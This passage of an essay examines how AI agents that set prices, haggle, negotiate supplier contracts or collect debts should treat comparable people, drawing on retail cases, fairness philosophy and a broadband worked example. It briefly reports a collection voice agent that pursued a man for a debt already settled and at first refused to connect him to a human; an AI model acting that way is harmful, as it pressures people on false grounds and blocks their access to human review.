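# How AI agents that price, negotiate or set contract terms should treat comparable people

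## How AI agents set terms for one person at a time

Some firms now let AI agents set prices and contract terms. An AI agent is a system that runs on a language model (the kind of AI that reads and writes text) and acts without a person approving each step. The agents discussed here quote prices, bargain over them and offer terms. The party an agent acts for, usually the firm, is its principal. The person on the other side of the deal is the counterparty, who may be a customer, borrower, tenant, worker or small supplier. Because the agent deals with each counterparty separately, two people who want the same thing on the same day can pay different amounts, and neither normally sees what the other paid.

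Sellers once commonly set prices one shopper at a time. CBS News' *Why AI could end the price tag as we know it* dates the change to the 1860s, when the retailer John Wanamaker introduced fixed prices in his Philadelphia department store. The economics columnist Schrager (2026) points out in *AI is bringing haggling back to holiday shopping* that some customers would have paid more than a fixed price, while others find it too high and leave. Economists tend to favour charging people different prices because more of them can then afford to buy. Schrager's example is the airlines, which lowered fares for travellers on small budgets once they could charge others for seats and bags. But people resent learning that somebody else paid less, especially when the seller has worked out their budget and charged accordingly.

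### Three ways of setting terms

A posted price is the same for everyone who looks at it at a given moment. The firm may still change it from hour to hour, raising it when demand is high, so early and late buyers can pay different amounts.

Personalized pricing means using data about a person to set a price for them. Many US laws and campaigners use the term "surveillance pricing". The customer can accept or refuse the price but cannot negotiate it, and may not know that other people see a different one.

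A negotiated price starts from an opening offer and changes as the two sides make counteroffers. The customer has some influence over the final price, though some people negotiate much better than others.

Firms mix these methods. The mattress company Nectar Sleep UK let shoppers either buy a mattress with a bedding bundle at a set price or haggle with a chatbot over the mattress alone, according to TechRadar's *I tried to bully an AI chatbot*. An agent can also personalize its opening offer for each customer and bargain from there.

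### One deal from start to finish

The chatbot at Nectar was Nibble, made by a London start-up of the same name, and many of the public accounts of machine haggling are about it. In one of the fullest, the marketing chief of Industry West, an online furniture shop with about 50 employees, described the shop's use of Nibble to the trade publication Digital Commerce 360.

A deal begins with the mandate, meaning the limits and aims the firm gives its agent. Industry West let Nibble agree to discounts up to a maximum that varied by product, and put the "Negotiate Price" button on roughly 70% to 80% of its catalogue. The shop set those limits, not the software company. Such a mandate usually contains or implies the firm's reservation price, which is the lowest price a seller will accept or the highest a buyer will pay.

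An agent can also set terms using data it holds or infers about a customer. On the page for its shop plug-in, Nibble advertises promotional rules by product, category or "customer cohort", and triggers that open the chat when a visitor moves to leave the site, returns several times or lingers on a page. As a result, one customer may get the chance to haggle and another may not, before either has typed anything.

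The agent then makes or invites an opening offer, and concessions follow. TechRadar's sleep editor opened the chat at Nectar, got distracted for ten minutes and returned to find the bot had cut its opening price to £550 for a double mattress. The editor offered £483, the lowest previous price on record. Nibble refused, then dropped to £525 and £524.50, and they settled at £490. At Industry West, the bot also promoted the goods by citing their materials and warranty, and it mildly mocked very low offers.

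The final terms are set when the agent and the customer agree. At Industry West, they came as a discount code for that one shopper, which expired within 48 hours. Nibble's plug-in also gives the merchant a dashboard with customers' chat logs, so the firm can compare what it offered to thousands of people, while each customer normally has only one conversation to judge by.

The language model's freedom within this sequence varies. Zowie, a vendor of customer-service AI, describes in *What can an AI collections agent do?* (2026) a system in which a separate engine sets every offer to a debtor and the AI agent only communicates it. Nibble's chief executive, Rosie Bailey, called her product a hybrid of the company's own models and generative AI, so it only partly fits the definition of an AI agent. The difference affects fairness because anything in the conversation may change the price when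 the model chooses it between a floor and a ceiling. If fixed rules produce every figure, the customer's wording can change the price only if the rules take account of it.

A shopper told Industry West's bot that she had bought four bar stools there a few years earlier and wanted a fifth for less. Nobody had programmed the bot for that case, so it used its discretion. It answered warmly and issued a discount code within its permitted range. The marketing chief was pleased because a good human representative would have done the same. Another owner of four stools who did not think to mention them might well have paid more.

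### Four sources of difference

Two customers under the same mandate can get different terms for four reasons. The first is cost to serve, which is what the firm spends to supply that person, including expected losses such as default or insurance claims. The second is willingness to pay, which is the most a person would pay rather than go without, and the firm can only estimate it. The third is how people bargain, meaning what they offer, how long they hold out and what they say, and the fourth is chance.

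A simple formula shows how the four combine:

p = c + s × (w − c) + e

Here p is the price, c the cost to serve, w the firm's estimate of the customer's willingness to pay, s the share of the gap between c and w that the firm keeps, and e a random amount. If a chair costs £400 to supply, the firm expects the customer to pay up to £600, and bargaining splits the gap evenly, the price is £500. The table changes one quantity at a time.

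| Customer | c | w | s | e | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First customer | £400 | £600 | 0.5 | 0 | £500 |
| Delivery costs £30 more | £430 | £600 | 0.5 | 0 | £515 |
| Firm expects a higher limit | £400 | £700 | 0.5 | 0 | £550 |
| Bargains harder | £400 | £600 | 0.3 | 0 | £460 |
| Same in every respect, different luck | £400 | £600 | 0.5 | £5 | £505 |

Real agents need not follow this formula, and some leave out one of its terms. When Industry West described its set-up, Nibble used only the discount rate, not the shop's margin, so the cost of serving a particular shopper had no direct effect. The estimate w may also be unreliable. Two people with identical budgets can get different estimates because one of them lives in an expensive ZIP code. Schrager gives this as an example of something a merchant might charge more for.

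The role of a shopper's conduct is easier to see in the Nibble stories. The members of TechRadar's sleep team, who knew the mattress's price history, got much lower prices than their colleagues on other desks. A secret shopper for the retail-technology site RTIH haggled over five items in a sale at the fashion retailer ASOS, where everything started at £5, and thought that a kind tone brought better offers than a snarky one. This is one person's impression from a handful of chats with nothing held constant, so it only justifies running a proper test.

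Comparable people can get different prices by chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same words. A firm may also choose to vary its prices at random, as the grocery-delivery company Instacart did in its price tests. An outsider can't easily tell whether a lower price came from luck or skill. TechRadar's editor paid £490 and a teammate got the bot down to £487.99 for what seems to have been the same mattress. *To get a discount from this mattress company, you have to negotiate* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) describes a customer of the mattress company Eve Sleep who reported in July 2024 a price of £870, down from £940, and another person who replied on social media that his lowest was £862. Both gaps are small, and nobody recorded enough about either pair to show whether the lower price came from better haggling.

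The firm can also change the agent's instructions between one customer and the next. In ASOS's first sale, the bot went as low as £3.10 on a £5 item. In the second, the same RTIH shopper found that the largest discount was around 20%. Two shoppers who behaved identically in the two sales would have paid different prices. Anyone comparing how two customers were treated therefore has to check that the agent had the same instructions for both.

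### Haggling in online shops

By mid-2024 Nibble had sold its technology to more than 200 sellers of goods such as jewellery, furniture and car parts, and took 2% of each sale. ASOS introduced it that August for stock from the brand River Island, according to Mintel's *Asos introduces AI chatbot for shoppers to haggle prices* (2024). Bailey told the marketing magazine MediaCat that Nibble had handled over a million negotiations and planned to move on to contracts with several terms. The podcast Retail Disrupted (2025) describes it as agreeing deals in under a minute on anything from luxury watches to a broadband subscription.

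These are mostly the company's own figures. Industry West's are more informative because they track shoppers through to purchase. Of those who started a negotiation, 28% reached an agreement, and 11% of that group went on to buy, or about 3% of everyone who haggled. Since most agreements never became sales, a log of agreed discounts is a poor guide to what people paid. The average agreed discount was also below 20%, so a first-time customer who got 20% off for giving an email address did better than the typical person who bargained. Those who neither haggled nor gave an address paid the list price, and for many products the widest gap was probably between them and everyone else.

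Firms like the arrangement because they can give up margin only where that wins a sale, instead of offering everyone a discount. When the fashion retailer Oh Polly adopted Nibble in 2025, one shopper got a dress down to £76 from a sale price of £88. In RTIH's *The price isn't right*, a spokesperson for the payments company Dojo said that some shoppers welcomed the savings while others were frustrated by price differences between customers.

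### Supplier contracts at Walmart

An agent can also bargain on behalf of a buyer. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about a fifth of its supplier agreements were boilerplate because hiring people to negotiate them would have cost more than it gained. In early 2021 its international division began a three-month pilot in Canada, in which a chatbot from Pactum negotiated with 89 suppliers of things the stores use, such as shopping carts. Walmart wanted better payment schedules and was willing to compromise on its standard right to terminate the contract. It also let the chatbot offer suppliers chances to grow their business in exchange for lower prices. Program on Negotiation's *Chatbot Negotiations*, which draws on a *Harvard Business Review* article by Remko Van Hoek and colleagues, reports that the chatbot closed deals with 64% of the suppliers, in 11 days on average, and saved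 Walmart 1.5%. By late 2022 the share of suppliers reaching a deal was 68% and the savings were 3%, and Walmart had extended the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa.

The pilot used an earlier generation of the technology. The system built its negotiation scripts from scenarios that Walmart's buyers supplied, and a current language model would have far more room to improvise. The figures also describe the results from Walmart's side. An average saving of 1.5% could mean that every supplier conceded about the same or that a few small firms conceded a great deal. In interviews afterwards, 83% of the suppliers that had closed deals spoke well of the process, but that figure excludes the third or so that had not closed one. Still, the case shows that price is often only one of the terms being negotiated. One supplier may accept a lower price for more business and another may accept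 slower payment for a safer contract, and it is not obvious which of them got the better deal.

### Loans and debts

The stakes are higher in consumer credit, where agents negotiate with people who are short of money. *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that lenders have begun to use AI to arrange payments for late borrowers under the lender's rules and to help them choose a hardship programme, with staff reviewing cases in which the borrower still cannot afford the terms. *IA já conduz 93% das negociações de dívidas sem atendente humano* (Machado da Costa, 2026) reports that Fintalk, a company in Brazil, claims AI conducts 93% of debt negotiations without a human attendant and raises the amounts recovered by at least 20%. The 93% presumably covers only Fintalk's own business. Higher recoveries benefit the creditor, but the increase does not show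 which debtors paid more or whether they could afford to.

Errors in a collection agent's data can also lead it to treat someone who owes nothing as a debtor. Futurism, citing a report in *WIRED*, describes a call that a Seattle man named Ben got from "Eve", a voice agent of the collection company ProCollect, about a $266 dispute with a former landlord that he had already settled. Eve asked whether he wanted to pay by card or bank transfer and at first refused to connect him to a person. A human employee eventually confirmed that he owed nothing, so an error in a file had caused him to be treated differently from other people who owed nothing. *Искусственный интеллект стал коллектором* (Рудич, 2026), based on the same report, adds that one supplier, Altur, makes more than 2.5 million calls a month to debtors, and that lists of debts pass from buyer to buyer and are full of mistakes.

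### Agents on the other side

Customers have started to use agents of their own. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) explains that Grok Bot calls businesses and negotiates bills for paying subscribers, who are legally responsible for the calls. Schrager expects shoppers' agents to find the merchant who charges less, which would limit how much any one seller can charge. These agents may help people who hate haggling, but they may also replace differences in personal skill with differences in software quality. Anthropic's Project Deal, a trial market with AI agents on both sides, allowed researchers to examine that possibility.

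Some of the differences in these cases are easy to defend, such as charging more for a delivery that costs the firm more. Others look harder to justify, such as basing the price of a fifth bar stool on whether the customer thought to mention the first four. Many cases fall in between, and firms, customers and lawmakers disagree about when two people in the same position may get different terms.

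## What an agent acting for a firm owes the people it deals with

An AI agent that sells for a firm is supposed to get good terms for that firm, and whatever a customer saves usually comes out of the firm's margin. But the agent also decides what thousands of people pay, and people expect anyone with that much say over others, such as a tax officer, to treat like cases alike. The agent is therefore partly an opponent in a bargain and partly an official. A customer who learns that someone else paid less for the same chair may ask why. She might expect an opponent to answer "we thought you would pay more", but she would not accept that answer from an official.

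The duties fall on the firm that writes the agent's mandate and, to a smaller extent, on the company that trains the model, because software can't owe anything in the way a person can. Asking what the agent owes is short for asking what the firm should tell it to do.

### Comparative and noncomparative justice

In a 1974 article, the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished comparative justice, which concerns how a person is treated relative to others, from noncomparative justice, which concerns what a person is due regardless of how others are treated. *On the Identification of Fair Auditors to Evaluate Recommender Systems* (Telukunta and Nadendla, 2020) illustrates comparative injustice with a bank that lends to only one of two applicants with similar credit histories, jobs and salaries. The bank should have lent to both or refused both. Comparative justice also requires treating different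 cases differently, and the paper's example of a violation is a government that imposes the same tax on two industries although one pollutes twice as much as the other.

The collection agent that pursued Ben, the Seattle man, for money he did not owe did him a noncomparative wrong, meaning that he could complain without knowing how it treated anyone else. The two TechRadar colleagues negotiated slightly different prices for apparently the same mattress. Both agreed to a price well below the opening offer, and the one with the higher price can complain only by comparison with the other.

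A lender that charges every borrower a ruinous rate passes the comparative test and fails the noncomparative one. Still, the two tests are connected. Write f(x) for the right price for person x, and g(x) for the price the agent charges. Telukunta and Nadendla count a system as noncomparatively fair, to within a margin ε, if g(x) is always less than ε away from f(x). For two people x and y whose right price is the same, it follows that

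|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ |g(x) − f(x)| + |f(x) − f(y)| + |f(y) − g(y)| < ε + 0 + ε = 2ε

If everyone pays within £5 of the right price, two comparable customers can never be more than £10 apart.

Somebody has to supply f. Telukunta and Nadendla give that task to a human auditor, but warn that the auditor may discriminate too. An auditor assessing a loan can at least start from the chance of repayment. But a mattress may have no right price, only a range that both sides would accept, and then a customer has to judge the price mostly by comparing it with what other buyers paid.

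### Three accounts of the agent's role

On one account, the agent is an advocate, like a lawyer or an estate agent. It should get the best terms it can for its principal, and it owes the counterparty only honesty and obedience to the law. It may keep its lowest price to itself, but it may not call £490 its final offer when it is authorised to accept £450, or invent a rival buyer. The argument for this account is that each side of a bargain expects the other to look after itself, and either can refuse. The business ethicist Juan Elegido takes a similar view. Coker and Izaret (2020), in *Progressive Pricing*, quote his conclusion that price discrimination (charging different prices for the same product when costs do not explain the difference) is morally neutral, so businesspeople may use it to advance their legitimate interests.

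But advocacy works best when both sides have an advocate, and most shoppers still bargain alone against a system that has closed many deals. Being honest with each customer also doesn't ensure that comparable customers are treated alike, since an agent could tell two people the truth and still charge one twice as much as the other.

An accountable advocate also bargains for the firm, but the firm must be able to give a reason for each difference in terms. The reason has to be what actually produced the difference, and it has to apply to everyone else in the same position. If delivery to an island adds £30 to one customer's price, every islander should pay the £30. Firms may object that customers who know the reasons will game them, but a firm could give the customer a general reason and an auditor the exact one. A more serious problem is that people can explain almost any difference afterwards,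 and a language model will write a plausible explanation on request whether or not it is true. The firm therefore has to fix the permitted reasons before the agent starts work and record which ones the agent uses.

An administrator applies one schedule to everyone, as a tax office does. The schedule may have many entries, but two people who match on all of them get the same terms, whether or not they haggle. This guarantees that like cases are treated alike, but different cases may be treated alike too if the schedule leaves out something important, as the pollution tax did. A schedule also works badly for cases nobody foresaw. An administrator would have given nothing to the shopper who asked Industry West's bot for a discount on a fifth bar stool, unless somebody had thought of a rule for returning customers. But the other owners of four stools, who never asked, would have had no grounds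 for complaint.

| Why one customer pays more | Advocate | Accountable advocate | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her delivery costs £30 more | Acceptable | Acceptable if everyone with that cost pays it | Acceptable if the schedule includes delivery |
| The firm thinks she would pay more | Acceptable where lawful | Depends on whether this is a good reason | Acceptable only as an entry in the schedule |
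| She bargained less | Acceptable | Depends on whether this is a good reason | Unacceptable |
| The model happened to answer differently | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

The choice among these roles depends partly on what the customer stands to lose. Someone who dislikes a mattress price can go to another shop, while a borrower in arrears can't pick another creditor. Pure advocacy is hardest to defend in the borrower's case, where an administrator seems the natural choice. The agent in Zowie's collections system is already close to an administrator, because it has no say in the offers. For ordinary goods, the accountable advocate leaves room for bargaining, though that role depends on deciding which reasons are good.

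### Whether scale changes the duty

A salesperson in a furniture shop sells a few sofas a week, forgets most of the haggling and doesn't know what a colleague across town agreed to. Two customers may pay different prices without anyone knowing, and the salesperson can fairly plead ignorance. An agent's deals, however, can all go into one log. The argument from scale is that a firm that can look up both prices in a second, and could as easily have charged the same, has to justify the difference.

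One objection is that if a discount for Alex takes nothing from Bill, the shop's knowing what both paid doesn't give Bill a claim he lacked before. Elegido compares the discount to a gift from the shop owner to Alex, which Bill has no right to share. Steinberg (2019), in *Big Data and Personalized Pricing*, replies that a discount she gives as the shop's owner is preferential treatment, unlike a gift she makes as a friend with her own money. The reply seems right for AI agents, which have no money or friends of their own, so whatever they give away, they give on the shop's behalf.

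Airlines and supermarkets kept central records long before language models, so the argument applies to any firm that sets individual terms centrally. With agents, it also applies to haggling, which used to depend on the individual salesperson. A model may have no access to its other conversations, in which case only the firm can compare the terms people receive, and the firm has the duty to do so.

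If a firm's duties depend on what its records show, it might keep fewer records. It would be better to base those duties on what the firm could easily have found out, so that it can't escape them by deleting its logs.

Scale also increases the harm. Salespeople have different habits, so a customer who does badly with one can try another. A single agent that overcharges some kinds of customer by £3 will do so in every branch, which adds up to £3 million over a million such deals. All this gives a firm less excuse for leaving an unjustified difference alone, but it does not show which differences are unjustified.

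### Cost to serve

Higher cost is the reason people accept most readily for charging one customer more than another. If a customer costs more to supply but pays the same, the other customers or the firm must cover the difference. In telephone surveys published in 1986, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler found that people thought it fair for a firm to pass on higher costs, but 82% thought it unfair for a hardware shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. People let a firm protect its usual profit but object when it profits from customers having little choice. The survey questions described human sellers, so the answers show what people think of these reasons, not how they would react to an AI agent that used them.

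Even when prices are based on cost, it is not obvious what equal treatment means. Steinberg describes two definitions of price discrimination from the economics literature. Under the first, a seller discriminates if the ratio of price to cost differs between buyers. Under the second, a seller discriminates if the gap between price and cost differs. Suppose a chair costs £400 to supply to one customer, who pays £500, and £430 to supply to another. Equal ratios give the second customer a price of £537.50, and equal gaps give £530. A mandate to "reflect the cost" does not settle which of these the agent should charge.

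The main argument against using cost to justify different terms is that much of the cost is a forecast. A lender charges a borrower for the defaults of other people who resemble him, even though he may repay in full. Some customers also cost more through no fault of their own, for example because of a disability, and the law limits which costs firms may pass on.

### Willingness to pay

In 2000, shoppers discovered that Amazon was charging different customers different prices for the same DVDs. The economist Paul Krugman called such pricing "undeniably unfair: some people pay more just because of who they are." Marcoux (2006), in *Much Ado About Price Discrimination*, disputes the underlying idea that treating buyers equally means charging them all the same price. At a price of $5, someone willing to pay up to $10 gains $5 from the purchase, while someone willing to pay up to $5 gains nothing.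 Equal prices produce unequal benefits, so someone who believes in equality has to say what should be equal.

Elegido's answer is noncomparative. A price is just if it prevails in an open market, meaning one without a legal or natural monopoly. In his example, as Coker and Izaret quote it, a traveller arrives at a hotel late on a wet night, pays $300 and learns at breakfast that another guest booked online for $80. The traveller has no complaint if a substantial portion of guests pay $300, but it would be suspect if one guest alone had paid $500.

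When an agent sets a separate price for each person, there may be no price that a substantial portion of customers pay. Coker and Izaret use this as an objection to Elegido, whose rule requires such a price. They imagine 100 buyers, whose maximum prices run from 1 to 100, and a firm that charges each of them half their maximum. Nobody else pays as much as the buyer with the highest maximum, so Elegido's rule would lower her price from 50 to 49.5, then to 49, and so on until enough other buyers paid at least as much as she did. Coker and Izaret see no point in this, since she pays the most but also gains the most. Their objection is reasonable if the firm knows her maximum, but if it has only guessed, tying her price to what other people pay protects her from a bad guess.

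Coker and Izaret, of the Boston Consulting Group, think charging by willingness to pay is better than charging a single price, as long as the firm takes only a share of what each person would pay. They argue that people with more money tend to be willing to pay more and miss the money less, and that some products could not exist under a single price. Their example is a program that costs $100,000 to develop and $1 a copy to supply. Of its possible buyers, 2,500 would pay up to $30, 2,500 up to $10, 5,000 up to $5 and 10,000 up to $1. The best single price is $30, which brings in $72,500 after the cost of the copies, so the firm loses money. If each group pays its own price, the firm brings in $115,000 after the cost of the copies, and everyone gets the program.

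Steinberg accepts much of this but still objects. If a shop charges everyone $5 for milk, and Bill would pay up to $20 and Alex up to $4, only Bill buys. If the shop instead charges each of them the most they would pay, both buy and the shop takes in $24. But Bill loses the $15 he used to keep, and Alex pays exactly what the milk is worth to her, so the whole gain goes to the shop. Steinberg argues that markets are worth having because they leave buyers better off, and that buyers protect themselves by shopping around, which no longer helps if every seller charges each person her limit.

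Steinberg also imagines the firm being open about how it sets prices. In a message, the firm tells Bill that his price for some DVDs is $40 because that is the most he would pay, and that Alex will pay $16. The reason is true and the firm applies it to everybody, yet Bill learns from it that he does not have the same standing as other customers. This is awkward for the accountable advocate, because giving the reason strengthens the complaint.

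This case is arguably extreme. Steinberg assumes that firms face little competition and know each buyer's limit perfectly, but conceded in 2019 that no firm could yet do so. A firm that took half of the surplus would leave Bill with something, but an agent told to maximize margin has no reason to stop at half. Coker and Izaret expect customers' anger to restrain firms, and some evidence supports this. Mazrekaj, Verhagen and colleagues (2024), in *Does Price Personalization Ethically Outperform Unitary Pricing?*, cite a field experiment with over 50,000 customers, who bought less from a retailer after learning that it had sold the same product to others for less.

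Su and Li (2026), in *Consumer Fairness Concerns and Price Discrimination of Two-Sided Platforms*, model buyers' anger at paying more than others on a platform that charges both buyers and sellers. Buyers who pay the higher price p_H instead of the lower price p_L suffer a loss of γ(p_H − p_L), where γ lies between 0 and 1, and some of them leave. A platform that earns a lot from its sellers narrows the gap, because each lost buyer also costs it sellers' fees. One that earns mainly from buyers keeps the gap despite the complaints. The platform has this reason to narrow the gap only if buyers know what others pay, and customers who each chat privately with an agent usually do not.

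### Whether poorer customers gain

Much of the appeal of personalized pricing is that poorer people may pay less. The Sling, a site about competition policy, disputes how much this helps them. Its example is a grocer who breaks even on a dozen eggs at $2.50 and sells them for $3. With personalized prices, the grocer can also sell to a shopper who would pay at most $2.65. In a passage that CCIA, a technology trade association, quotes and criticizes, The Sling argues that this shopper is no better off, because she pays $2.65 for eggs worth $2.65 to her. CCIA answers that the example assumes an implausibly large profit margin and an algorithm that can read minds. That answer has some force, because a real seller that wants the sale will often charge her less than the most she would pay, which leaves her better off.

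The bigger weakness is that willingness to pay is not the same as wealth. Coker and Izaret divide it into how much a person would miss the money and how much she expects to gain from the product, which can have opposite effects on what she will pay. Someone without a car may pay more for delivery than a richer neighbour who can drive to the shop. Mazrekaj and colleagues reran Coker and Izaret's comparison with other incomes and benefits and found that personalized pricing does not always do better. People also misjudge what they will gain. Mazrekaj and colleagues cite research showing that gym members overestimate how often they will go, and a firm that prices by willingness to pay can charge them more because of that mistake. A discount for students or pensioners helps people with less money more reliably than an agent's guess about what each of them would pay, and anyone who qualifies can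 claim it.

### Need

Need can mean having little money, which gives people a claim to pay less, or having no alternative, which lets a firm charge them more. A single estimate of willingness to pay mixes the two.

John Locke gave an example of the second kind, in which a ship that has lost its anchors meets another with one to spare. He thought the captain with the spare anchor should sell it for the price she would ask of a ship in no distress. Elegido makes a related argument against tying fairness to the most a buyer would pay, since a seller who charged a desperate customer less than that would then be acting unfairly. Coker and Izaret accept both points. They allow a higher price for a customer with a higher income, but if the customer simply expects to gain more, they want a check for price gouging and exploitation.

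An agent can apply that check only if it keeps track of why somebody would pay more. A customer who types "I need it by Friday" has revealed that the order is urgent, but not how much they earn. In the 1986 surveys, about nine in ten people thought it unfair for a landlord to raise the rent by more than planned after learning that the tenant had taken a job nearby. An agent does something similar when it holds out for more after a customer mentions a deadline. Mazrekaj and colleagues recount that Uber charged surge fares after the London Bridge attack of June 2017 because demand had jumped. It refunded passengers from the area once it realized what had happened. An agent's mandate could forbid it from the start to use a customer's urgency in setting terms.

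If a firm charges poor people less, somebody has to make up the difference, and customers may have to disclose embarrassing facts to an agent that works for the firm. But a service may depend on unequal prices, as in Elegido's example of a doctor's office in a poor rural community that can stay open only if some patients pay more than others.

### Loyalty

Firms reward regular customers because keeping them is cheaper than finding new ones, so a loyalty discount partly reflects cost. Many people object to such discounts, though. In a 2005 survey of 1,500 American adults that Mazrekaj and colleagues cite, 76% said it would bother them to learn that others paid less for the same products. Even if they themselves were charged less because a shop wanted to keep them more than other people, 72% said it was not OK. Loyalty cards are still common, perhaps because anybody can get one.

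Some firms do the opposite and charge regular customers more, expecting them to stay anyway. Su and Li mention public complaints about this. The food-delivery platform Takeaway.com said it would not tailor prices to its customers, while Booking.com and Uber carried on without giving a substantive answer. "Loyalty" here just means willingness to pay, and it is hard to imagine a firm telling a regular customer that this is why their price is higher.

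The customer who had bought four bar stools got her discount because she mentioned them. If past purchases are a good reason for a discount, the firm should look them up for every customer.

### Bargaining skill and chance

A customer who haggles has some say in the price. Steinberg counts haggling among the ways buyers can hold their own against sellers, and objects to personalized pricing partly because it removes that option. A customer who spends half an hour getting £50 off has also done some work for the discount.

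However, the work of haggling is worth nothing to the firm, and the customer who accepted the first offer cost no more to serve. Skill at haggling also depends on confidence, free time and fluency in the language. Without haggling, a firm could offer everyone roughly the average of what hagglers now pay, which would bring in similar revenue if about as many people bought. It would not need to charge everyone the top price, though it might argue otherwise. A firm that wants to keep haggling can set the agent's floor and ceiling close together, so that skill makes less difference.

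Drawing lots is a fair way to decide who gets something that only one person can have, because everyone has the same chance of getting it. This doesn't justify random discounts, because a firm can divide a discount among its customers. An agent that takes £10 off for half its customers at random could take £5 off for all of them. Firms do learn from random price tests, which is a reason to run short ones with small price differences.

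Luck under a public rule is easier to accept. In another of Steinberg's examples, Bill pays $20 because he missed the deadline for a $4 offer. He knows why he paid more, and the offer was open to him. A customer who pays £5 more because a language model happened to word its reply differently has no such explanation.

### What developers tell their models

Companies that train models also publish guidance on how the models should behave. In January 2026 Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in training. The constitution puts ethics above helpfulness, so an agent built on Claude should not do wrong merely because it would be useful to the firm. It mostly explains reasons instead of setting rules. Anthropic's announcement says that rules make a model more predictable and easier to test but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, so the constitution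 keeps only a few absolute rules, for especially high-stakes behaviour. A £10 price gap between two shoppers is not that serious, so the agent would have to use judgement. Judgement helps with cases like the fifth bar stool, but an agent that judges each conversation afresh can treat comparable customers differently, so a firm that wants consistent terms has to require them in the agent's mandate.

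OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In March 2026 OpenAI gave fairness as one reason for publishing its models' intended behaviour, arguing that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does so that they can question it. This is close to the reasoning behind the accountable advocate, but it concerns a model's general behaviour. A customer could read about that behaviour and still not know why her quote was £30 higher, because that depends on the firm's mandate and data.

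The guidance also keeps changing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update on 18 August 2026 that added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another on 29 October that included clearer guidance on memory and personalization. Memory would let an agent recognize a returning customer and treat her better or worse than other customers.

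### An agent that serves both sides

An information fiduciary is a third party to whom people can disclose sensitive information, under a duty not to use it against them. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a language model in this role. In January 2026 they paired 344 adults in the United States to negotiate the sale of a fictional web domain from a geography teacher who had bought it by mistake to a small business owner who wanted it. In the control group, the pair's deal was final. In the other group, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side privately for three minutes and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted.

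A buyer with a launch date hides it during the negotiation because the seller could hold out for more. Once the price is binding, she can safely reveal the date, and she may find that the seller wants a quick sale too.

Both sides accepted the new deal in 65 of 75 pairs. Average satisfaction was 5.64 on a seven-point scale, against 4.90 in the control group, and participants also rated their agreements as fairer to both sides. The model kept the original price in 73 pairs and lowered it in two. Its proposals added other terms, such as the payment date and who would handle the transfer. Only 12 of the original agreements had included any terms besides the price. Yang and Nyarko caution that the control group had no interview at all, so the attention or the promise of a "win-win" may explain part of the difference. They also measured what people said about their deals, not what the deals were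 worth.

The model in this experiment protected the two people it dealt with, but it did not represent either of them. Yang and Nyarko did not test whether comparable buyers got comparable deals. Prices hardly changed, so a buyer who had bargained badly still paid more than one who had bargained well, though the other terms may have been better.

Yang and Nyarko also discuss a long-running objection to information fiduciaries, which they attribute to Lina Khan and David Pozen. The objection is that a company that has to be loyal to its shareholders cannot also be loyal to its users, and that the label may mainly serve to put off tougher regulation. Andrew Tuch replies that the law often deals with people who owe duties to several parties at once. Yang and Nyarko add that their model serves two people in one transaction and makes no money from what they tell it. An agent that bargains for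 a firm serves only the firm, which can profit from what a customer tells the agent, such as her deadline. A firm could offer a separate, neutral system after the price is final, but it would have to keep what customers tell that system from the agent that sets their next price.

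## How to decide which people are comparable

A customer who says a firm charged her more than other people in her position has to say who those people are. Her comparators are the people she compares herself to, and the comparator class is everyone who counts as in the same position for that decision. The firm and the customer can agree on what each person was charged and still disagree about whether her price was fair, because they have different comparator classes in mind.

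### Four customers on one broadband plan

Suppose an internet provider's agent sells the same broadband plan to Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev. Chloe costs €34 a month to serve, and the others cost €30 each. Ana and Dev asked for a discount in the same way. Ben did not ask.

| Customer | Monthly cost to serve | Monthly price | Margin over cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | €30 | €42 | €12 |
| Ben | €30 | €55 | €25 |
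| Chloe | €34 | €46 | €12 |
| Dev | €30 | €48 | €18 |

If everyone on the same plan counts as comparable, all four should pay the same. The provider then has to explain why Chloe pays €4 more than Ana, who pays the least, and why Dev pays €6 more and Ben €13 more.

The provider may answer that it is fairer to compare what it earns from each customer after costs. By that measure, it earns the same from Chloe as from Ana, because Chloe's extra €4 only covers her extra cost. But it still earns €6 more from Dev and €13 more from Ben than from Ana.

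The provider may also want to consider conduct, so that two customers are comparable only if they have the same plan, cost the provider the same amount and bargained in the same way. Ben is then no longer comparable to Ana because he never asked for a discount, and Chloe is not comparable because she costs more. Only Dev is still comparable to Ana, and none of the provider's reasons explains the €6 difference between them.

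| Comparator class | Chloe's extra €4 | Dev's extra €6 | Ben's extra €13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same plan | Unexplained | Unexplained | Unexplained |
| Same plan, comparing margin over cost | Explained by cost | Unexplained | Unexplained |
| Same plan, cost and conduct | Explained by cost | Unexplained | Explained by not asking |

Dev did everything Ana did and still pays more, so Dev has the strongest complaint. Ben pays the most, but his complaint depends on whether asking is a good reason for a discount, and he may say that nobody told him he could ask.

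The provider could end the inequality by lowering Dev's price to €42, raising Ana's to €48 or charging them both €45. Comparing Dev with Ana is not enough to choose among these options. Someone also has to decide what the plan ought to cost, which is a question of noncomparative justice.

A firm can allow for a permitted reason such as cost either by matching or by adjusting. Matching means comparing Ana only with other customers who cost €30, which leaves Chloe with no comparators. Adjusting means subtracting the cost from each price and comparing what remains, so Chloe keeps all three comparators. But adjusting works only if somebody knows how much the reason should change the price. An extra cost of €4 plausibly justifies an extra €4, but nobody knows how many euros a request for a discount should take off the price, so a firm usually has to match on conduct.

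Under matching, adding a reason to a firm's list can split a class but never merge two classes, so it can remove unexplained price differences but never create them. A firm that chooses its reasons after seeing the prices can keep adding them until no unexplained differences remain, which is another argument for fixing the list in advance.

### How the law picks comparators

Legislators had to decide which people are comparable long before firms used AI agents. They wrote their tests with human sellers and fixed tariffs in mind, but the tests generally apply to a firm whatever tool it uses to set prices.

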